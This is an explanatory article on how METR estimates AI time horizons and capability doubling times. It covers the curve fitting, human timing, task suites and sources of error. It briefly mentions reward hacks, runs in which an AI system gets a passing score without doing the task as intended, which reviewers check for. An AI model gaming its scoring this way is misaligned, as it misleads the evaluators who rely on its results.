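# Estimating how fast AI capability doubles, and whether the rate carries over

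## What a capability doubling time is

A capability doubling time is how long it takes for some measure of what a technology can do to double. The idea comes from the study of populations, savings and other quantities that grow by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. For artificial intelligence, the best-known estimate comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR tracks the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. By then the doubling time had fallen to roughly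 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took the figure from the news site The Information.

### Growth by a constant percentage

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Every doubling then takes the same time, so one number can describe the whole curve. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% interest, for example, grow exponentially and take 35 years to double. Under linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. A quantity that gains one hour every month goes from 1 hour to 2 in one month, then takes two months to reach 4 and four more to reach 8.

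If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T months, then after t months it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Economists and biologists more often write the same curve with a continuous growth rate r, as N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt). After one doubling time the quantity has doubled, so e^(rT) = 2, and therefore

T = ln 2 / r, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

In practice people usually read T off a graph with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 hour to 2 hours takes up as much room as the step from 4 to 8. Exponential growth, which curves ever more steeply on an ordinary graph, becomes a straight line on this one. With logarithms to base 2 the line is

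log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T,

and its slope, 1/T, is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is one over the slope.

Suppose the longest tasks an AI system can manage go from 1 hour to 8 hours in 12 months. That is three doublings, since 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, so the slope is 0.25 doublings per month and T is 4 months. The other formula gives the same result, since r = ln 8 / 12, or about 0.173 per month, and 0.693 / 0.173 is about 4. If growth was exponential, the longest manageable task was 2 hours at month 4 and 4 hours at month 8. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it was, because a jump from 1 hour to 8 hours in the last week of the year would give the same T.

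To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, raise 2 to the power 12/T.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

The small difference in months between METR's 2025 and 2026 doubling times compounds into a large difference in task length. Starting from one-hour tasks, two years of growth leads to 11-hour tasks at the 2025 rate and roughly 100-hour tasks at the 2026 rate.

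### Why a percentage score cannot keep doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Doubling has a clear meaning here because transistors can be counted, and the unit sets no maximum. An AI system's ability has no such natural unit. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually the percentage that the system gets right.

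If an AI system scores 40% on a benchmark, later systems can double that score only once, because the maximum is 100%. As scores approach 100%, the benchmark saturates, meaning that it no longer distinguishes good systems from better ones. A graph of the scores then flattens even if the systems keep improving at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues say that individual benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly. That leaves researchers without a common scale for systems as far apart as GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, from 2025.

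Percentage scores can also mislead well below the ceiling, because equal increases in score need not be equal gains in ability. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy, 30 are middling and 10 are very hard. Going from 20% to 40% may only require solving 20 more easy tasks, while going from 90% to 95% means solving half of the hardest ones. The score also depends on the mix of tasks. If another 100 easy tasks were added, a system that solves all the easy tasks and no others would go from 60% to 80% without having changed.

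One could instead measure how long the error rate takes to halve, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. In theory, this removes the ceiling. But the result would still depend on the mix of questions, and once few errors remain, a handful of faulty questions would determine it.

METR measures a task's difficulty by its human time, meaning how long the task takes a skilled person. It gives each AI system a time horizon, which is the human time at which a fitted curve puts the system's chance of success at 50%. A time horizon can keep doubling because, unlike a percentage, it has no maximum.

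Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2 at 2 seconds and that of o3, a 2025 OpenAI system, at about 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold rise, or nearly twelve doublings, in roughly six years, which works out to a doubling about every six months. Their published doubling time is longer, at 207 days. It comes from a line fitted to all the systems rather than just the two at the ends, and the difference arises largely because o3 sits above that line.

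Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that a time horizon, unlike a transistor count, is a statistical estimate and not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. They reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the worry about equal steps still applies to time horizons, at least over part of the scale.

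Saturation also remains a problem, because any actual set of tasks has a longest task, even though hours have no maximum. In May 2026, METR warned on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

### Dates, records and confidence intervals

Calculating a doubling time requires a date for each AI system as well as a measure of its capability. Kwa and colleagues use the release date, which they define as the day the developer first announced the system to the public. Their doubling time therefore describes how capability grows over calendar time among publicly released systems. It does not measure progress per dollar or per unit of computing power, and it excludes systems that companies keep private.

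Trend estimates generally use only frontier systems, those that set a new record on the measure when they came out. Companies also release small, cheap systems that nobody expects to be the best, and a line through all of them would mix the pace of the leaders with the companies' choices about what to sell. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, includes 14 AI systems, 11 of which set records. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used to calculate the horizons, so the exponential pattern, which they do not dispute, comes from the data and is not forced by the method.

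A different selection of tasks would have changed each of these figures somewhat, and a confidence interval indicates by how much. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time if it were repeated many times with fresh samples. Kwa and colleagues give an interval of 166 to 240 days for their 207-day doubling time, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 a year.

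Intervals for single systems are far wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings, which would be over a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to saturation, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to make the system fail.

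An interval also accounts only for the kinds of error that the procedure varies. If the people METR timed were all slower than typical professionals, every new sample of tasks would have the same bias, so the bias would not widen the interval.

### Level and rate

The growth rate can be known to within about 20% even when a single horizon is uncertain by a factor of several, because an error in the level of the horizons (their size at a given date) need not affect how fast they grow. Suppose every horizon on the graph is wrong by the same factor c. Because log₂(c × N) = log₂ c + log₂ N, the error moves the whole line up or down by log₂ c but doesn't change its slope, so the doubling time is still right.

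METR's data come close to this. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every system's horizon rises together, so Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any particular horizon. When they required 80% success instead of 50%, horizons shrank by a factor of four to six, but the doubling time was 204 days, compared with 207 at 50%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

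If the measured level is too high, AI will reach a given threshold later than forecast. If true horizons are a tenth of the measured ones, the delay is log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the 2025 rate and 12 months at the late 2026 rate.

An error distorts the estimated growth rate when it differs between one end of the scale and the other. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, though the public data were not enough to tell. Human times for hard tasks would then be too short, which would lower the horizons of recent systems in particular and make growth look slower than it was. Changing the tasks can also change the estimated rate. With the January 2026 task set, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the fitted growth since 2023 was faster.

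### Three extensions of a fitted rate

A fitted doubling time describes only the AI systems, tasks and years used to estimate it. Most people interested in it want to apply it to other systems, tasks or years.

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to later dates and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, though they warned that the trend might change. Faisal reports that by November 2026 the best systems were completing tasks about a working week long. Going from 40 hours to 167 is about two doublings, which would take 14 months at the old rate and 7 at the new one. These projections assume a constant doubling time, but METR's estimate of it has roughly halved in under two years.

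A doubling rate measured on one kind of task may not carry over to others. METR's measurements come mainly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can check the answers. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, although capability levels differ greatly between fields. It is less clear whether the trend holds for tasks whose answers no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a trial in which AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, though the newest systems came closer than those of a year before. A few such trials don't provide enough data to estimate a rate.

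The last extension is from benchmarks to real work, where tasks depend on colleagues, background knowledge and aims that nobody has fully written down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, the chart would overstate the horizon for real work by about five doublings, or 18 months at the newest rate, but the doubling time would still carry over. Naam argues, however, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. If that holds up, real work has a longer doubling time than the chart shows.

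## How pass-or-fail results become a time horizon

METR's raw data are a table in which each row records one AI system's attempt at one task, whether it passed or failed, and the task's human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the procedure that turns this table into one time horizon per system. A later revision added the word "software" to the paper's title and newer systems such as o3 to its data. METR has since expanded the set of tasks twice.

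### Choosing the tasks

The first suite, TH1, has 170 tasks. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps in a developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR needed these short tasks because AI systems from before 2023 could do little else.

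Kwa and colleagues describe a three-second task in which the test-taker picks the shell script (a file of commands for a computer to run) from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. In their 56-minute example, the test-taker works out from sample files how to convert one format into another, then writes a program to do it. In their eight-hour example, the test-taker takes a working program that simulates trades and rewrites parts of it to run on a graphics processor, aiming to make it 30 times faster without losing any features. Tasks of about an hour are the shortest that could be economically relevant projects on their own.

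A program scores each attempt, so the instructions must state what counts as success. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task, since each fix reveals problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

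### Timing people

For TH1, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the people had studied at one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558, about half, at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

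A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people need 1 hour, 1 hour and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8, or 2 hours. The ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes, because the slow attempt counts for more. Taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the logarithms of the times, which suits a scale on which every doubling is an equal step. ErnestScribbler points out that this method ignores the failed attempts and treats the result as exact.

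The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed human time of eight hours. For other tasks where too few people succeeded, or nobody tried, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. In TH1, researchers estimated 21 of the human times. In the second suite, TH1.1, each task that people were timed on typically had about four attempts, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks take their human time from an expert.

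### Running the AI systems

An AI system needs extra software to attempt a task that takes many steps, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the system tools, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Staff pick the scaffold and fix spurious failures using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the system on the main tasks, limiting its running time and how much text it can process.

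Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on every task, and METR later settled on six runs per task. One evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails and staff have to check the results. They look for reward hacks, in which a system gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Scoring is automatic, but software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

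Many tasks can only be passed or failed. Others produce a numerical score, which METR converts to a pass or a failure using a threshold meant to represent human performance. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score that human participants were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A run that just misses the threshold is counted as a failure, the same as a run that achieved nothing.

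Some tasks are so similar that a system that passes one will often pass the others. METR groups such tasks into families (79 in TH1.1) and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of 1/3, so the family counts as much as three unrelated tasks rather than nine.

### Fitting the success curve

The next step is to estimate how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the log-odds of success, because a straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually drop below 0% or rise above 100%. The odds of success are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so an 80% chance means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below it, with no limit in either direction.

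METR then assumes that the log-odds fall by the same amount each time human time doubles:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the human time in minutes. Since log₂ 1 = 0, α is the system's log-odds on a one-minute task. The difficulty slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling. Plotted as a probability against log₂ t, the result is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. Statisticians call it a logistic curve.

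Each AI system gets its own α and β. A program searches for the values that make the system's passes and failures most probable. Each run has a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the curve gave to the actual result. If the curve predicted a 90% chance of success, the loss is 0.11 for a pass and 2.30 for a failure. The program multiplies each loss by the task's weight, adds them up and chooses the α and β with the lowest total. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that until March 2026 the group's program mistakenly included an extra penalty, which moved the estimates away from the best fit.

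The 50% horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are zero. Setting α − β log₂(t) = 0 gives log₂(t) = α/β, and therefore

50% horizon = 2^(α/β).

For any other success rate q, set the log-odds equal to ln(q/(1 − q)) and solve for t:

horizon at q = 2^((α − ln(q/(1 − q)))/β).

Suppose system A has α = 6 and β = 1, and system B has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. For both, α/β is 6, so the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β), where ln 4 is about 1.386. For system A, this is 2^(6 − 1.386), or about 24 minutes. For system B, it is 2^((3.6 − 1.386)/0.6), or about 13 minutes.

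| Human time | System A's chance of success | System B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98% | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 88% | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 12% | 23% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 2% | 8% |

Systems A and B have the same 50% horizon, but A is more reliable on short tasks and B is more likely to succeed on long ones. A is the better choice for someone who needs dependable help with 15-minute jobs.

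The ratio of a system's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is 2^(1.386/β), so it depends only on the difficulty slope β. In METR's data the ratio is between four and six, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.69 and 0.54. System B is therefore the more realistic of the two.

At higher success rates, the slope matters even more. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 2.6 minutes for system A and 19 seconds for system B. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them well would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect system could not reach 99% if scoring errors made 2% of the shortest tasks impossible to pass.

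### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours are a person's working time. METR says that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they have less to look up. The calculation doesn't use the AI system's own working time, so a system that took twice as long to produce the same passes and failures would have the same horizon.

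A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system can do any job that takes someone two hours. The tasks cover only a few technical fields, and the people METR timed were new to the code they worked on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, two hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The AI systems' results were consistent with what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than what the maintainers' times would predict.

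A system with a two-hour horizon can pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having even odds on each one. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. With even odds on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Retrying would have helped GPT-5 on at most about a third of the tasks.

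The 50% is thus an average over tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's definition treats METR's tasks as a sample from a large hypothetical pool. The success curve at t is the system's average chance of passing the tasks in that pool with human time t, and the 50% horizon is the t at which that average is one half.

### Why METR uses human time

Kwa and colleagues credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of describing AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do, which he proposed in 2023, before METR's chart. Ngo's "one-month AGI", for instance, is a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month to do the task.

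Some benchmarks make AI systems look weak compared with people because their makers kept questions that the best systems available at the time got wrong. Kwa and colleagues give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. One reason to prefer human time to an ordinary benchmark score is that METR can time a person on a task without knowing how any AI system will do on it.

How long a task takes humans also predicts AI success well. When Kwa and colleagues averaged the results of all the systems they tested on each task, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. If the relationship were weak, the chance of success would hardly change between a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one, and a time horizon would be nearly meaningless.

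METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original results, suggests that length matters so much because AI systems often seem to have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it would complete 60 steps in a row 55% of the time, but 240 steps only 9% of the time.

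Real systems can recover from some errors, and they have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI system. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't fully comparable, because o1 could do more of the tasks and so its failures came on harder ones.

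### Item response theory

METR's method borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for tests of people. Suppose one student gets 8 questions out of 10 right on a hard exam and another gets 9 out of 10 on an easy one. The raw scores don't show who is better. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using the full record of who answered what. A question is hard if even strong students tend to miss it, and a student is strong if they get hard questions right. In the simplest version,

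log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty,

so a student has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals their ability.

METR's formula has the same form. If h is the 50% horizon, then α = β log₂(h), and the success curve becomes

log-odds of success = β × (log₂(h) − log₂(t)).

Here the system's ability is the logarithm of its horizon, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time. The gap between them is measured in doublings, and β is the change in the log-odds of success per doubling. A 16-minute task is two doublings below a 64-minute horizon, so the log-odds are 2β. That gives a success probability of 88% for system A and 77% for system B, as in the table.

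Item response theory normally estimates the difficulty of tasks from the test-takers' own results, whereas METR sets it in advance by timing people. METR can therefore fit each AI system's curve separately, and adding a new system doesn't change the horizons of the others. Ability is also measured in a unit that people understand, time, whereas an ordinary item response score of 1.7 means little except in comparison with other scores. Nguyen and Fithian mention an earlier example of tying ability to something outside the test, the Lexile Framework for reading.

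The disadvantage is that METR's formula gives two tasks with the same human time the same difficulty, even if every AI system passes one and fails the other. Ordinary item response theory would give them different difficulties based on those results. GPT-5's results show that tasks with the same human time often differ in difficulty, which is one reason a horizon depends on which tasks METR includes.

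Both approaches work best if the same tasks tend to be hard for different AI systems, because otherwise no single ranking of difficulty would fit them all. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the results of different systems (1 would be perfect agreement), so a common scale captures much, but not all, of what they can do.

### From TH1 to TH2

As AI systems improved, they began to pass most of the long tasks in TH1, which left too few failures to show clearly where a success curve crosses 50%. In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1.

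| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with timed human attempts | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also revised 53 others, changing the task itself, its human time or both. The tasks it removed or revised mostly had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

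The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for the strongest systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic system from late 2025, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the human times for 26 of the 31 long tasks are estimates, and the interval doesn't account for errors in them. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from tasks whose human times are uncertain.

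METR also changed the software it uses to run evaluations, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran five AI systems on the TH1 tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria; GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 minutes with Inspect. METR concluded that the change of software explained only a small part of the difference between the suites. The tasks mattered more, and METR thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. It accepts that TH1.1 therefore measures something slightly different from TH1.

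Newsroom America reports that TH2, the November 2026 suite, adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, as well as more open-ended ones. Difficulty is still based on how long human testers take, but timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take up to 160 hours of skilled work. At that rate, 16 such tasks would take more hours than METR spent timing people for all of TH1, and many of the attempts would probably fail.

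Open-ended tasks are also harder to score as pass or fail. A data-conversion program either produces the right files or doesn't, but research can be good in several ways, and someone has to decide how good it must be to pass. A stricter threshold turns some passes into failures, which lowers the horizon even if the AI system's work is the same. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in the title of their update, describing AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

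## How errors in tasks, human times and curves change the estimate

An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones, or new AI systems differently from old ones.

### Shifting the scale and stretching it

Suppose the human times that METR records are related to the true ones by

recorded time = c × (true time)^γ,

with both in minutes. The factor c makes all tasks look longer or shorter in the same proportion. The exponent γ stretches the scale if it is above 1 and squeezes it if it is below 1. In logarithms,

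log₂(recorded time) = log₂ c + γ log₂(true time).

The success curve then crosses 50% at a different place. If a system's log-odds of success are really α − β log₂(true time), then in terms of recorded time they are

α + (β/γ) log₂ c − (β/γ) log₂(recorded time).

This is zero when log₂(recorded time) = log₂ c + γ × α/β. So a true horizon of h shows up as c × h^γ, the same distortion that affects the tasks. If the true horizon doubles every T months, the measured one is

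c × (h₀ × 2^(t/T))^γ = c × h₀^γ × 2^(γt/T),

which doubles every T/γ months. The factor c has no effect on the doubling time, and γ divides it. A true doubling time of 4 months would read as 3.3 months if γ were 1.2, and as 4.4 months if γ were 0.9.

Only large timing errors would produce those values of γ. With c = 1 and γ = 1.2, METR would time a one-minute task correctly but record a true eight-hour task as 27 hours. With γ = 0.9, it would record the eight-hour task as 4 hours 20 minutes. Thomas Kwa makes a similar point in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026). Because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the measured doubling time much. If the error grew steadily from nothing for the shortest tasks to a factor of two for the longest, γ would be about 1.08, and a true doubling time of 4 months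 would be measured as 3.7 months.

The same factor-of-two error distorts the estimated doubling time more if it all arises on a short part of the scale. Tasks of one hour and 16 hours are only four doublings apart. An error that grows to a factor of two over that range adds an apparent fifth doubling, so γ is 1.25 there, and a true doubling time of 4 months is measured as 3.2 months. The long-run trend would barely change, but growth would seem to speed up just as the best AI systems reached tasks of an hour or more. Kwa credits this worry to a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a systematic error in estimating their length could have misled METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

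### Errors in the human times

Several of METR's choices about human times have mostly the same effect as c. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Timing engineers from the leading AI companies would lower them, because those engineers are faster than the people METR hired. Kwa regards these choices as judgement calls and says that making them consistently mattered most. They matter for comparing an AI system with a particular team, but much less for estimating a growth rate.

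ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found that the doubling time hardly changed, also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed more than six to finish it. Kwa says METR left such attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

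The gap between a 28% rise and a 47% rise is a fifth of a doubling. Even if the oldest system had the smaller rise and the newest had the larger, the gap would hardly change a trend that covers many doublings.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. That bias would affect the estimate through γ. Suppose the people who attempted eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who attempted one-minute tasks, with speed rising steadily in between. There are 8.9 doublings from one minute to eight hours, but the recorded times would span only 7.9. That makes γ about 0.89, so a true doubling time of 4 months would be estimated as 4.5 months.

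Time limits also make growth look slower than it is. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the people METR timed had an incentive to drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours. If half of them need 5 hours for a task and the other half need 12, only the fast half finish, and the recorded time is 5 hours instead of the whole group's geometric mean of 7.7. One-minute tasks don't have this problem, so the limit shortens the recorded times of long tasks relative to short ones.

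Where METR has no usable human timing for a task, it relies on an estimate, which could be too high or too low. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* measured the size of these errors using tasks that had both an estimate and a timing. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's time was only slightly better, with 80% within a factor of three. Averaging several people's times reduces the error for timed tasks, but it doesn't improve the estimates for tasks without timings.

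In an online discussion, Barry relayed someone else's less favourable figure, that only 60% of estimates fell within a factor of three. Korenblit, a data science student, built a statistical model of the timing errors and found that using this figure changed the results little. Korenblit also found that people's times contain more extreme values than the bell-shaped distribution Barry assumed would predict. When a task has only two or three timed attempts, one very slow person can change the recorded time a lot.

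Errors of this size may largely cancel across METR's hundreds of tasks. They matter more for the newest systems, whose horizons depend on a few long tasks, most of which have only estimated human times.

### Too few long tasks

In 2025 the horizons of the best AI systems were between one and four hours. The LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range, so getting one or two more of them right could raise a system's horizon significantly.

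The post's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which on its own would suggest a horizon above an hour. But it had no successes on tasks of two to four hours, and this pulled the whole curve down, below the system's actual results on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. shash42 suspected that the two-to-four-hour group had only six tasks and that most were cybersecurity contests, a subject on which Anthropic may have avoided training its systems. If so, the horizon was low partly because of which subjects the tasks of that length happened to cover.

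A commenter on the post noted that small differences in score become much larger when converted to hours. Across all of METR's tasks, o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, but the time horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3.

shash42 went further and argued that the success curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. With a fixed difficulty slope and only each system's overall score, the post reproduced a straight line on the logarithmic chart. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that other curves give an exponential trend too, and showed one with a cruder curve. The researcher's explanation was that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while AI systems' scores on them have been rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter had estimated success rates using only tasks of similar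 length, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider confidence intervals. The exponential trend therefore doesn't come from METR's choice of curve. It does depend on steady gains in score, and would have stopped if the scores had stalled.

These replies don't deal with shash42's concern about training. The subjects of METR's tasks are public, and AI companies are keen to improve on them, particularly machine learning and cybersecurity. Nathan Witkin, who published *Against the METR Graph* in January 2026, made a related argument in a comment at Transformer, a news site. METR had pointed to similar trends on other benchmarks. Witkin answered that those benchmarks have the same faults as METR's, since many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading companies train hard for all of them. Agreement between benchmarks is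 weak evidence if the same errors affect them all.

Witkin's first two complaints affect the estimated rate only if the error varies along the scale. Training can distort the rate even when the human times are correct, because it inflates the horizons of newer systems more than those of older ones. If the true doubling time is T months and training inflates horizons by a factor that doubles every D months, the measured horizon doubles 1/T + 1/D times per month. With T = 4 and D = 24, the measured doubling time is 3.4 months. Every benchmark that companies train for would show some of the same acceleration.

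In his January note, Kwa answers METR's critics in general and doesn't name Witkin. He grants much of the point about training. Companies train AI systems on tasks that a program can score, and a program can score METR's tasks too. Kwa says it would be hard for METR to build tasks that don't overstate real performance at all, because they would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. He still stands by the long-run trend as a measure of progress on software and research tasks.

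Barry tested a narrower possibility, that AI systems had seen METR's actual tasks in training. About 15% of the tasks are public. Dropping them raised or lowered most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in TH1.1 are all public. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at making programs perform better, which is what these tasks require. Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A 40% drop is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at a 4-month doubling time.

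METR calculates the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 by repeatedly drawing new samples from the tasks it has. The interval is very wide and allows for a different selection of those tasks, but not for kinds of long task that METR never included. Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the results, ahead of any choice about the analysis.

### Why a flatter curve raises the newest horizons

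Because METR has few long tasks, a strong system's horizon depends heavily on its results on shorter ones. Suppose a strong system has log-odds of 3 on a 15-minute task, or a 95% success rate. If its log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, they reach zero after five doublings, at 8 hours. If they fall by only 0.5, they reach zero after six, at 16 hours. The same change in slope shortens the horizon of a weak system with log-odds of −1.5 on the 15-minute task, from 2.7 minutes to 1.9 minutes.

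The gap between the two systems has grown from 7.5 doublings to 9, the same increase that γ = 1.2 would produce. Anything that flattens all the success curves in this way makes strong systems look stronger, weak ones look weaker and growth look faster.

METR's programming mistake, the extra penalty that it removed in March 2026, had this effect. The penalty grew with the square of the difficulty slope, so the fitted slopes were slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The correction is large enough to explain why METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell 17%, from the about 14.5 hours first announced to 11 hours 59 minutes.

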